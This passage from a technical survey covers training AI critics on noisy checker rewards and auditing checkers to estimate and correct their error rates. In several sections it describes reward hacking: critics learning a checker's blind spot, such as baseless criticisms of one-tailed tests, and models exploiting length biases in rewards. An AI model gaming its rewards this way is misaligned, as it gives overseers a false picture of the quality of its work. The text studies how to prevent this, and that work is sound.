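One result doesn't fit this distinction, because it shows that errors a model can't learn aren't always harmless. Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as reference answers. The model could hardly have learned to match them, yet its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The rewards carried almost no information, so theory predicts that the model would drift in no particular direction, but training evidently amplified some harmful part of the drift.

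### Supervised learners

Models that learn from labels don't influence which errors are in their data, but they may copy them. Early work on image recognition was reassuring. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled handwritten digit. On average, each image then had its right label 11 times in 101 and each of the nine wrong labels 10 times. A network trained on this mixture still recognised more than 90% of new digits.

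The networks also performed well when items were more often mislabelled as classes they are easily confused with. This fits the theory that networks can tolerate some structure in the noise as long as the right label is still the most common one for each kind of item. A checker with a blind spot breaks this condition because it gives most items of some kind the wrong label.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied labels with less tidy errors in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, training strong language models (the students) on labels from much weaker ones (the supervisors). The students regularly became more accurate than their supervisors, and larger students agreed with the supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. The students still copied some of the mistakes. On some tasks, their accuracy against the true labels rose and then fell during training as they began to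 fit the supervisors' errors. Adding a loss term that gave more weight to the student's own confident predictions reduced the copying.

The students could resist because they already knew a lot about the tasks. A strong critic may have the same advantage over a mechanical checker. In an exploratory part of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, two frontier models from 2026 read programs without running them and tried to distinguish sound programs from confirmed wrong ones that the weak tests had accepted. Their AUC was between 0.89 and 0.96, so they could detect errors that the tests had missed. But these programs came from a much weaker model. When two frontier models judged their own programs, their AUC was only 0.62 and 0.64.

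This knowledge may protect a critic less than it protected those students. A weak model's mistakes are often irregular, so a student learns the task more easily than the mistakes. A mechanical checker's mistakes can follow a rule as short as "flag every one-tailed test". A strong critic's knowledge may contradict the rule, but the critic can also learn the rule from very few examples. None of these studies tested which effect is stronger.

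### Critics trained on mechanical rewards

Researchers have trained critics with reinforcement learning, though mainly to improve another model's work. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic of computer programs. A separate model revises each program on the critic's advice, and the critic earns a reward if the revised version passes every test. Before training, they discarded about 7,600 of the 26,443 problems because of malformed tests and other defects, which removed some of the errors from the reward signal.

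On a set of difficult programming problems, the share of programs that passed rose from 7.9% before revision to 11.8% after one round of criticism and 15.2% after three. The critic also became better at judging whether a program would pass. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged 61.2 over passing and failing programs before training and 69.1 afterwards. Reinforcement learning added only 0.55 points of this gain. The rest came from an earlier supervised stage, in which the critic learned from criticisms that a model had written with access to the test results. These scores are calculated by taking the test results as correct, so they can't show whether the critic also learned the tests' mistakes.

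A reward based on revision also reinforces some baseless criticism, even if the tests are perfect. If the original program is correct and the other model ignores the bad advice, the revised program passes and the critic still gets the reward.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a related problem when they trained critics on school mathematics, using three rewards based on whether another model's revised answer was right. Two of the rewards produced a critic that was too cautious and left wrong answers uncorrected. The third gave the highest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, and produced a critic that also led the other model to abandon right answers. Each critic became better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

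The reward measured something other than sound judgement. Checker errors can't explain this problem, because Xi and colleagues treated their checker as accurate. They fixed it by first rewarding the critic when its verdict on the original answer matched the checker's, then keeping that reward when they added a reward for revision. This fix makes the checker's accuracy more important, because it rewards the critic for agreeing with the checker.

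### What carries over to a critic of research

The experiments that deliberately varied the checker's errors all used models that solve problems. Applying their results to critics takes some inference, and how far they apply depends on how the critic is trained.

The "python" experiment is the closest match to a critic rewarded for confirmed criticisms, because such a critic chooses what to criticise. In the earlier example, 20% of its criticisms concern real flaws and 24% concern sound one-tailed results, which the checker always flags. The mean true reward is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so the baseless criticisms have a conditional advantage of −0.5. They are common and always wrong, a combination that led to collapse in arithmetic. If the critic hardly ever raised one-tailed tests, the same checker error might never matter. The train experiment gives a reason to keep watching,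 though, because a critic that has learned to find the easy flaws may turn to baseless criticisms once only hard flaws remain.

Training a critic on labels or on agreement is closer to the experiments with wrong references, since the critic doesn't choose its papers. But the critic is worse off in one way. A mathematics model has to find a particular wrong answer before it can earn a reward for it, while a critic has only two verdicts to choose from, so it can nearly always produce the wrong one.

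The result from the leaky tests is the most hopeful for developers, but it may not apply to checkers that repeat the same error. The errors in the leaky tests had no common feature, so what the model learned on one task didn't help it on the next. But a checker that mishandles one-tailed tests makes the same mistake on every paper that uses them, so each false flag strengthens the same habit in the model.

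## Estimating the checker's error rates from an audited sample

The corrections described earlier need α and β, which the checker's verdicts alone do not reveal. An audit estimates them by comparing the verdicts with true labels. The number of items and how the auditor chooses them determine what the audit can show.

### Why auditing only the flags is not enough

Auditors naturally start with the flags, because false alarms cause complaints and there are usually far fewer flags than unflagged items. Suppose a checker has processed 10,000 reported results and flagged 1,500 of them. An auditor examines 200 randomly chosen flags and finds that 60 are false alarms. The estimated false discovery rate is therefore 30%. This does not estimate α, which is the share of sound results that the checker flags, because most sound results are among the 8,500 unflagged ones that the auditor has not examined.

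Suppose the auditor now examines 300 random unflagged results and finds a flaw in 6. Scaling both samples up to the full batch gives these estimates:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 450 | 8,330 | 8,780 |
| Flaw | 1,050 | 170 | 1,220 |
| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

So α is 450/8,780, or 5.1%, and β is 170/1,220, or 13.9%. J is 0.81, which makes this a fairly good checker even though 30% of its flags are benign.

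The checker's overall flag rate shows that 30% is the wrong value for α. When J is positive, the checker flags flawed results more often than sound ones, so that rate can't be lower than α. Here the flag rate is only 15%.

The scaling is inverse-probability weighting, in which each audited item counts as 1 divided by its chance of being chosen. A flagged result had a 200 in 1,500 chance, so it counts as 7.5 results, and an unflagged one counts as 28.3. Without the weights, the audited sample would give an α of 60/354, or 17%, and a β of 6/146, or 4%. Both are badly wrong, although the J they imply, 0.79, is close to the right value. With the weights, an auditor can oversample any kind of item, as long as every item's chance of being chosen is known and above zero.

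Estimating a checker's error rates requires an audit, because false positives and false negatives offset each other when only totals are compared. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

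### How precise the estimates are

The estimate of β is based on only six flawed results among 300 audited unflagged results. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged results with a flaw is about 0.7% to 4.3%. This gives between 63 and 366 missed flaws in the batch, and a β between about 6% and 26%. The interval for α is much narrower, about 4% to 6%.

β is so uncertain because a small error in the missed share applies to 8,500 results. Near the estimate, each percentage point in that share changes β by about six points. The table shows how the interval shrinks if the auditor examines more unflagged results and still finds flaws in 2% of them.

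| Unflagged results audited | Flaws found | 95% interval for β |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 6% to 26% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 9% to 19% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 11% to 17% |

The best way to divide the auditing effort depends on whether α or β matters more. Putting about nine-tenths of the effort into unflagged results gives the most precise estimate of β, and putting the same share into flagged results gives the most precise estimate of α.

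These intervals assume that the audited results are independent, which is doubtful when several come from one paper. Schmidt's two papers accounted for 30 of statcheck's false flags. If an auditor takes ten results from each of 30 papers, and errors within a paper have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 results provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of review comments made the same point. It allowed for correlation within papers by bootstrapping whole papers. Each of 10,000 rounds drew 82 papers at random with replacement and recalculated the result, to show how much it varied.

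### Estimating the flaw rate in a new batch

Once α and β are known, they can convert the flag rate of a new batch into an estimate of its flaw rate. If F is the share of results with a flaw and G is the share flagged, then G = α + JF, so

F = (G − α)/J.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. If the checker flags 22% of a new journal's results, the estimated flaw rate is (0.22 − 0.051)/0.81, or about 21%. For the audited batch, the formula gives the same 12.2% as in the table.

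The estimate inherits the audit's uncertainty. Moving β from one end of its interval to the other changes the new journal's flaw rate from 19% to 24%, however many results the checker processes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the estimate. In the notation used here, it is

[G(1 − G)/n + (1 − F)²α(1 − α)/m₀ + F²β(1 − β)/m₁]/J²,

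where n is the size of the new batch, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and flawed items in the audit. Only the first term shrinks as the checker processes more items. To improve small-sample intervals, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the audit counts for each true label.

They also suggest a small pilot audit, with about ten items of each true label, to decide how many more of each to collect. With the running example's error rates (α = 0.30, β = 0.10) and a flaw rate of 20%, the formula gives a ratio of about six sound items to each flawed one. But an auditor of research can't pick out flawed papers before examining them. Planting errors in sound papers would supply flawed items with little effort, though a checker may catch planted errors more or less often than natural ones. If the auditor samples by verdict instead, the variance formula doesn't apply directly,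 and the simplest approach is to bootstrap the flagged and unflagged samples separately.

The correction fails when one of the rates is estimated from very few labels. For one data set in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, only three labelled titles were outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so α is estimated at 3.2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 9%. If the judge had matched only 5% of all pairs, the data could not have ruled out a true match rate of zero.

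Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't use α or β. It starts from the flaw rate in a random audit of the new batch and uses the verdicts only to reduce chance variation. Suppose the audited results have a flaw rate of 21% and a flag rate of 24%, while the whole batch has a flag rate of 22%. The audit seems to have drawn slightly too many flagged results, so the method lowers the 21% by a fraction of the two-point difference. In simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the 95% intervals from PPI++, an improved version of the method, had coverage close to 95% even when J was low. However, every batch needs its own audit.

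### Mistakes by the auditor

The estimates so far assume that the auditor makes no mistakes. If the auditor instead recognises 95% of real flaws and sees a flaw in 1% of sound results, the estimate for flagged results hardly changes, because most of them do have a flaw. Among the unflagged results, however, the auditor reported flaws in 2%, and about half of those would be false alarms. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the auditor gives a true share of (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01), or 1.1%. The estimated number of missed flaws falls from 170 to about 90, and β falls from 14% to 8%.

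Cai and colleagues corrected for the same problem after using a small language model to recheck answers that their rule-based checker had rejected. The small model recognised 93% of right answers and accepted 3% of wrong ones. The correction changed their estimate only from 0.785 to 0.780. Those figures imply that the small model overturned about a quarter of the rejections it reviewed, and at that rate its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. An auditor with the same error rates would report flaws in at least 3% of the 8,500 unflagged results, even if there were none.

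The unflagged sample produces few claimed flaws, so a second expert can re-examine all of them with little effort. This removes most false claims but does not recover flaws that the first auditor overlooked. The auditor should also not see the checker's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form anchors people towards the judge's verdict by displaying it. In an audit of a checker, the same anchoring would make the estimates of both α and β too low.

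### Testing whether the errors are random

Under class-conditional noise, α and β don't vary with the features in the critic's input. An auditor can test this by dividing the items into strata and estimating both rates in each one. The strata must be based on features in the critic's input, because if the rates vary only with a feature that can't be inferred from that input, the noise is still class-conditional for the critic.

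Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 results mention a one-tailed test or a correction for multiple tests. A second, larger audit samples flagged and unflagged results in each stratum.

| | One-tailed or corrected | All other results |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Flagged | 400 | 1,100 |
| Benign, among audited flags | 150 of 200 | 30 of 220 |
| Flawed, among audited unflagged results | 6 of 300 | 6 of 300 |
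| α | 33.8% | 1.9% |
| β | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| J | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The two strata together have the same totals as before, including an α of 5.1%, but that average describes neither stratum. The intervals for α are about 32% to 35% in the first stratum and 1% to 3% in the second, so chance can't explain the difference. The intervals for β overlap widely, so this audit can't show whether the checker misses flaws more often in one stratum than in the other.

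Comparing the share of benign flags across subfields requires auditing only the flags, but it isn't enough to test whether the checker's errors are class-conditional, because that share also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a checker has an α of 5% and a β of 14% in two subfields, and that 2% of results have a flaw in one and 30% in the other. The share of benign flags is 74% in the first and 12% in the second, even though the errors are class-conditional.

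Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group and the difference, ΔJ, each with a confidence interval. This helps compare strata, but ΔJ can be zero even when the assumption fails. A stratum with an α of 5% and a β of 15% has the same J as one with an α of 15% and a β of 5%, so the auditor needs to compare α and β separately. Fiedler also warns that an interval for ΔJ that includes zero doesn't establish equality, since a small audit will nearly always produce such an interval.

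The strata in the table came from a suspicion about one-tailed tests. To look for patterns nobody suspects, a developer can train a simple model on the audited results that proved sound, to predict from the critic's input which of them the checker flagged. If the errors are class-conditional, the model should do no better than chance on sound results it has not seen. The same test on flawed results checks whether β varies with the input. Testing on new results is essential, because an auditor who compares 20 features at the 5% level should expect one false discovery even if none of them is related to the errors.

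### How large an audit must be to find a rare blind spot

A random audit will probably miss a blind spot that affects few items. If a blind spot affects a share s of the audited population, the chance that n random items include no affected item is (1 − s)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, n must be about 3/s. If the blind spot causes 1% of flags, the auditor needs 299 flags. If it hides flaws in 0.1% of unflagged results, the auditor needs about 3,000 unflagged results.

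One example may look like an isolated mistake. Five might be enough to reveal a pattern, but to have a 95% chance of finding at least five, the auditor needs to check about 9/s items, or roughly 900 flags in the first case.

The critic is trained on far more verdicts than an auditor can check, so it may learn a pattern found in only one verdict in 10,000. A random audit of 500 verdicts would have a 5% chance of including even one example of that pattern.

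A good guess about the cause of the errors greatly reduces the auditing needed, so the checker's manual and list of known bugs are good places to find strata. Suppose an auditor suspects that the checker always flags one-tailed tests. The auditor can draw results with one-tailed tests at random, ignoring the verdicts, and keep the sound ones. If α were 5% for these results, the chance that the checker had flagged all of the first three would be about 1 in 8,000. Weaker patterns take more results to confirm, and detecting a rise in α from 5% to 10% with 80% probability takes about 430 sound results in each stratum.

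### Rates that change during training

An audit estimates the checker's error rates on the population of items from which the auditor drew the sample. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the mix of items changes, provided that the checker's verdict depends only on each item's true label. Under that condition, α and β stay the same when a batch contains more flaws.

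It fails for the two strata above. Suppose 30% of a new batch mentions a one-tailed test or a correction, up from 10%, and the checker's rates in each stratum stay the same. Average α rises from 5.1% to 11.6%, and the flag rate rises from 15% to 21%. With the old rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a flaw rate of 19%, although the true rate is still 12%. Recalculating the averages from the stratum rates and the new mix would fix this if the auditor had chosen the right strata.

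Fiedler found that the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, and the interval for the difference ran from 0.13 to 0.46. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models can reverse a comparison between them. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected estimate put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. Successive versions of one critic may be more alike than two unrelated models, but rewarding confirmed criticisms can push a critic towards those that the checker wrongly confirms. A developer who reused the error rates from the initial audit could then conclude that the critic had improved when it had got worse.

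To keep up with such changes, Cai and colleagues estimate ρ₁, the share of right outputs that earn no reward, during training. At each step they send a random share c of the rejected outputs to the small language model for rechecking. If it finds that w of these are right, the estimated number of right outputs among all the rejections is w/c, by inverse-probability weighting. The other right outputs are among the a outputs that the checker accepted. If all accepted outputs are right,

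ρ₁ = (w/c)/(w/c + a).

Suppose the checker accepts 600 outputs and rejects 400. Rechecking 10% of the rejections (c = 0.1) means rechecking 40 outputs, of which 12 are right (w = 12). That implies 120 wrongly rejected outputs, so ρ₁ is 120/(600 + 120), or 17%. The denominator printed in the paper's main text omits the accepted outputs and the division by c. It would give 120/12, or 10, which is impossible because an error rate can't exceed 1. The appendix gives the full ratio.

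Each step's estimate is noisy because it rests on few rechecked outputs, so Cai and colleagues average it with earlier estimates, giving recent steps more weight. Heavier smoothing reduces the noise but delays the response to a real change. If each new estimate has a weight of 10%, the average lags about nine steps behind a steady drift.

Assuming that accepted outputs are right is reasonable for mathematics checkers, which rarely accept wrong answers, but not for a checker whose flags are often benign. If 30% of the 600 confirmed criticisms are baseless, only 420 are correct, and ρ₁ rises to 120/540, or 22%. ρ₀ is then 180/460, or 39%, which can't be found by rechecking only the rejections. In a later experiment, Cai and colleagues audited both accepted and rejected outputs to estimate the two rates.

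An error in the estimate of ρ₁ only shifts the forward-correction weights by a constant, so the online estimate may be more useful for detecting changes in the checker's behaviour than for computing the correction.

### Estimating the rates without an audit

Several methods estimate α and β from the noisy verdicts alone, assuming class-conditional noise. The oldest uses anchor points, which are items whose features leave no doubt about the true label. The value of η̃ = α + Jη is α for an item that is certainly sound (η = 0) and 1 − β for one that is certainly flawed (η = 1). A developer can therefore train a model to predict the verdicts and use its lowest and highest predictions as estimates of α and 1 − β.

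Without true anchor points, the method overstates both rates. In the three-group example, the chance of a flaw ranges only from 4% to 92%, and the method estimates α as 0.32 and β as 0.15, when the true rates are 0.30 and 0.10. Li and colleagues weaken the anchor-point requirement for problems with three or more labels, but with two labels their condition is equivalent to having anchor points of both kinds.

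The method also depends on the model's most extreme predictions, which are often its least reliable. *Dual T* (2020) tries to reduce this dependence by introducing an intermediate label, the model's own guess of the verdict. It estimates the rates in two steps:

1. At each anchor point, read off the model's probabilities for the two guesses.
2. For each guess, count how often the checker actually flagged the items concerned, then combine these shares using the probabilities from the first step.

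The counts in the second step can partly offset overconfident probabilities. The paper reports smaller estimation errors than those of the anchor-point method on several data sets. But the combination is exact only if the true label gives no further information about the verdict once the model's guess is known. This condition fails in the three-group example, where the method gives a J of 0.17 instead of 0.60 even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

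Confident learning, a method by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, replaces the extremes with counts of items for which the model's predictions are fairly confident. It treats an item as truly flawed if its predicted flag probability is at least the average for flagged items, and as truly sound if its predicted probability of no flag is at least the average for unflagged items. It then counts the checker's verdicts in each group and rescales the counts to match the total numbers of flagged and unflagged items. It also lists individual items whose labels look wrong, which an auditor could check first.

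The newest of these methods, by de Juan and colleagues, has guarantees for a finite amount of data. The developer splits the verdicts into two halves and uses the first to train a model that ranks items by how likely the checker is to flag them. The developer then ranks the second half with this model and chooses the cut-off above which the share of flagged items is highest, keeping at least a minimum number of items above it. That share estimates 1 − β. Repeating the procedure for unflagged items gives an estimate of α. The model only has to rank items well, and averaging over many items avoids the very slow convergence of estimates at a single point.

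The error bound has two parts. The first is at most 2/J times a measure of the selected group's impurity, which can arise when some items at the top of the ranking are sound. The second shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of selected items. For this ranking method, with 250,000 verdicts and the minimum group size used in the experiments, the second part is nearly 4, too large to constrain a rate between 0 and 1. A variant that trains a separate classifier for each possible cut-off has a tighter bound, about 0.12 with 100 cut-offs. In the experiments, the errors of both versions kept falling as the data grew, while those of the anchor-point method levelled off. De Juan and colleagues warn that their approach may struggle when one class is rare, which for a checker of research would mainly affect β.

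The table applies these methods to the two checkers from the three-group example, assuming unlimited data and a model that has learned the flag probabilities exactly.

| | Random errors: α, β and J | Blind spot: α, β and J |
|---|---|---|
| True average rates | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 |
| Anchor points or selected groups | 0.32, 0.15, 0.53 | 0.04, 0.00, 0.96 |
| Dual-T | 0.43, 0.40, 0.17 | 0.14, 0.05, 0.81 |
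| Confident learning | 0.32, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.94 |

All of these methods rate the checker with the blind spot as much more accurate than the other, because they use predictability as a measure of accuracy. That checker flags nearly every one-tailed result and few others, so its verdicts are easy to predict.

### Why verdicts alone can't reveal a blind spot

Other methods can fail in the same way, because a high flag rate for one kind of item can mean either many flaws or an unreliable checker. Each kind of item has one flag rate but three unknowns, η(x), α(x) and β(x).

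Class-conditional noise makes the problem nearly solvable because all items share the same α and β. With 100 kinds of item, there are 100 flag rates and 102 unknowns, and one anchor point of each type removes the two extra unknowns. If the error rates can differ for every kind of item, there are 300 unknowns, and collecting more data only gives more precise estimates of the same 100 flag rates.

Methods for instance-dependent noise must therefore add assumptions. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar items have similar error rates. That is plausible for people labelling photographs, but one-tailed results can all resemble each other and share the same high false-positive rate. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists other assumptions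 in use, including an upper limit on the error rates. A limit below 1/2 would assume that the checker has no blind spot where it is usually wrong.

More labels per item can replace such assumptions. *InstanT* (2023) states that three informative noisy labels for an item are necessary and sufficient to identify its transition matrix. With two classes, a label is informative if J(x) isn't zero. If three checkers err independently given the truth, there are seven unknowns, namely η(x) and two error rates per checker. Their verdicts have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies add up to 1, so they supply seven independent numbers. Two checkers would supply only three numbers for five unknowns. Even with three checkers, we have to know that they are better than chance, because swapping "flaw" and "no flaw" throughout fits the verdicts equally well.

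Three programs with the same limitation don't err independently. If all three assume that tests are two-tailed, they will flag the same sound one-tailed results, and their agreement will count in the calculation as evidence that those results are flawed.

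## Correcting the training signal or repairing the checker

Once an audit has found errors, a developer can either adjust the training signal for them or change the checker that makes them.

Adjusting the signal takes less work than repairing the checker. Cai and colleagues describe their corrections as lightweight hooks in an ordinary GRPO program. The corrections need only one or two error rates and work even if the developer can't alter the checker. A better checker may also improve results less than expected. According to Gupta and Joshi, a trained model called xVerify compares answers far more accurately than a rule-based checker, but using it as the reward raised scores by only 0.8 points. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards. It studies cheap language-model judges that grade answers against lists of criteria, and tests whether agreement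 with a stronger judge predicts how well the trained model performs. It does not separate the kinds of error, so it can't show that training tolerates patterned errors.

Repairing the checker can remove patterns of error that a correction based on average error rates leaves in place. In the blind-spot example, the correction removed none of the critic's 321 mistakes. If the developer changes the checker to recognise one-tailed tests, the 240 false flags disappear, and a critic trained on the new verdicts makes 116 mistakes, as many as one trained on true labels. Gupta and Joshi found no test of whether the corrections for noisy rewards work against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

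### Separate error rates for each kind of item

A developer can also keep the checker and give each recognisable kind of item its own transition matrix. In the larger audit described earlier, α was 33.8% for results that mention a one-tailed test or a correction, and 1.9% for all others. If backward correction uses the average rates, a sound result in the first group gets a target of (0.338 − 0.051)/0.81, or 0.35, on average. Using the group's own rates gives the correct average target of 0.

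The same change helps a critic that is rewarded for confirmed criticisms. In the first stratum, the reward is now 1.19 for a confirmed criticism and −0.61 for an unconfirmed one, so a baseless criticism gets an average reward of zero. This correction changes the direction of the policy gradient, while a correction with average rates only rescales it.

The method fails where the checker gives no information. Suppose that it flags every one-tailed result, so that α(x) = 1 and β(x) = 0. Then

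J(x) = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0,

and the formula for recovering the true probability, (η̃(x) − α(x))/J(x), becomes 0/0. Sound and flawed results all have the same verdict. The developer has to drop these verdicts or get the labels from somewhere else.

In the earlier version of the example, the checker also missed a random 10% of flaws, so J(x) was −0.10. The correction then works in principle, but it multiplies the variance by 100 and is very sensitive to errors in the audit. If the audit gives a β(x) of 0.08 instead of 0.10, a result with a 40% chance of a flaw appears to have a 50% chance.

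Dropping the verdicts on one-tailed tests removes 30% of the labels in the three-group example. The critic can still reach 116 mistakes if it applies what it has learned from other results to one-tailed ones. But it won't learn about flaws that occur only in one-tailed tests, such as halving a p-value without having predicted a direction.

Strata can also be too coarse. An α of 33.8% could mean that the checker flags a random third of the sound results in the stratum. It could also mean that the checker flags every one-tailed test, which make up about a third of those results, and none of the rest. In the second case, the stratum's matrix averages different error rates together, just as the overall average does on a larger scale. Dividing the stratum further requires auditing more items so that each part has enough.

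Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, let the kinds overlap. They describe each item as a mixture of parts, with weights hⱼ(x) that add up to 1, and give each part its own matrix Pⱼ. The item's matrix is approximately

T(x) ≈ Σ hⱼ(x)Pⱼ.

The method gets each item's weights by breaking the items' features down into parts, and assumes that the same weights apply to the errors. For example, an item that is 60% like a part with an α of 0.90 and 40% like a part with an α of 0.05 has an α(x) of 0.56. The method learns the matrices from anchor points, and needs at least as many of them in each class as there are parts.

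On CIFAR-10, an image benchmark with ten categories, Xia and colleagues report almost 10% higher accuracy than the best earlier methods when half the labels were wrong. But they drew each image's error rate from a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so hardly any image had a rate above 80%. The test therefore didn't cover a blind spot where the label is always wrong. Without known anchor points, which are items whose true class is certain, the method looks for items in the noisy data that resemble them. A one-tailed result that the checker always flags therefore looks certain to be flawed.

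In later methods, Cheng and colleagues assume that similar items have similar error rates, while Li and colleagues go back to one matrix for all items. No choice of matrix helps where J(x) is 0.

A correction also has to be very accurate when the model controls the feature that causes the errors. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a fixed model's scores as rewards. The scores favoured short answers, so four training runs each subtracted a different fraction of the estimated length effect. Answers became 35.2% shorter during training with no subtraction and 33.6% longer with the full subtraction. The paper interprets both changes as the model exploiting whatever length effect remained in the reward. A critic could similarly exploit a small error in a stratum's α by writing more of the criticisms that the correction rewards too highly.

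Judges that output a probability can also be calibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) fits two parameters on a small labelled set so that the judge's probabilities match the truth on average, and uses those probabilities as rewards. A mechanical checker has only two verdicts, so calibration would replace 1 and 0 with two other numbers, and GRPO's standardisation would cancel the change.

### Rewards corrected by random audits

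A developer who doesn't know the error pattern can pay for true labels on a random sample of outputs throughout training. Let r̃ be the checker's reward and r* the true reward. An auditor examines each output with probability π, and A is 1 for an audited output and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

r̂ = r̃ + (A/π)(r* − r̃).

To derive it, write the true reward as r̃ + (r* − r̃). The checker supplies the first term for every output. The second term is the checker's error, which only an audit can reveal, so each audited error counts 1/π times to stand for the errors that nobody examined. A equals π on average, whatever the output, so

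E[r̂ | x, y] = r̃ + (π/π)(r* − r̃) = r*.

The formula doesn't contain α, β or J, and the result holds for each output separately. The extra covariance that pushed the critic towards one-tailed tests therefore disappears, even if the error pattern changes during training.

Suppose the audit probability π is 0.02 and the checker wrongly confirms a criticism. The critic's reward is 1 without an audit and 1 − 50 = −49 with one, so its average reward is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 49 = 0.

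The audits must be random and accurate. The audit probability π may depend on the item or on the checker's verdict, as long as it is known and always above zero. If the auditor makes mistakes, r̂ is an unbiased estimate of the auditor's verdict, and the critic learns the auditor's systematic errors instead of the checker's.

The corrected reward is much noisier than the true reward. The correction adds variance only where the checker is wrong, and there it adds (1 − π)/π, or 49. If the checker is wrong on 10% of outputs, the added variance averages 0.10 × 49, or 4.9. A true reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so estimating the average reward equally well takes about 21 times as many outputs as with true rewards. Using only the audited outputs would take 50 times as many, so including the checker's verdicts reduces the number of audits needed by a factor of about 2.4.

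*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses the same formula to estimate averages and derives this variance. When π is the same for every item, its estimator reduces to the original version of the prediction-powered estimate described earlier, from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

The variance falls if the auditor concentrates on outputs where the checker is likely to be wrong. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) gives the best rule for estimating an average, which makes π proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For yes-or-no rewards, this is the square root of the error rate. If 20% of outputs are of a suspect kind with an error rate of 45%, and the rest have a rate of 1.25%, the overall rate is still 10%. The rule then audits 6% of the suspect outputs and 1% of the others. With the same number of audits, the added variance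 falls from 4.9 to 2.4. Auditing only the suspect outputs would leave errors in the others uncorrected.

Another option is to give the verdicts less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the prediction-powered estimate that multiplies every prediction by a factor λ. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ reduces its variance. PPI++ sets λ from the data, which is risky with few labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that PPI++ beats using the true labels alone only if the predictions correlate strongly enough with the truth. For normally distributed data, the minimum correlation is 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of true labels. That is 0.35 with ten labels and 0.10 with 102. The checker in the running example has a correlation of 0.49 with the truth, but its verdicts can't help in a stratum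 where J is 0.

These results concern estimates of averages, and in training, GRPO's standardisation undoes much of the correction. If seven criticisms in a group earn 1 and an audited one earns −49, the standardised rewards are +0.38 and −2.65, so the audit penalty no longer outweighs the false rewards it was meant to offset. The developer would need Dr. GRPO or a fixed scale to avoid this, and clipping could still weaken the largest corrections.

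A critic trained on labels can use the same formula with losses instead of rewards. An audited mistake then has a weight of 50 on the loss for the right label and −49 on the loss for the wrong one. These weights can cause the same overfitting as backward correction, but more severely.

Expert time may be the main obstacle. With 64 papers per step and eight criticisms of each, auditing 2% of the criticisms means about ten audits per step, or roughly 5,000 over 500 steps.

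No published training run appears to have used this estimator as a reward for a language model. The closest method, in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), obtains true labels for a few selected samples and mixes them with labels that need no outside source. Gupta and Joshi report that true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose the problems, but not when they were chosen at random. The failure with random choice isn't evidence against the audited reward if the true labels simply replaced the others. Without the factor 1/π, replacing a randomly chosen share π of the labels removes only that share of the bias, in this case 20%. This may also be why Egashira and colleagues had to use an accurate checker in every second step to prevent collapse.

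### Rechecking and repair

One way to repair a checker is to add a second one that examines only the cases where the first is likely to be wrong. In *TinyV*, the source of the audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers mentioned earlier, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recognise right answers among the rejections. They used 159,000 training examples, half of them right answers. During reinforcement learning, the small model rechecks an answer only after the rule-based checker has rejected it, which adds 6% overhead to training.

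Rechecking answers can recover training signal that GRPO would otherwise lose. Early in training, the rule-based checker marked every answer wrong on about 50% of questions, while larger language models did so on only 35%. So on about 15% of questions, the model answered correctly at least once but got no training signal.

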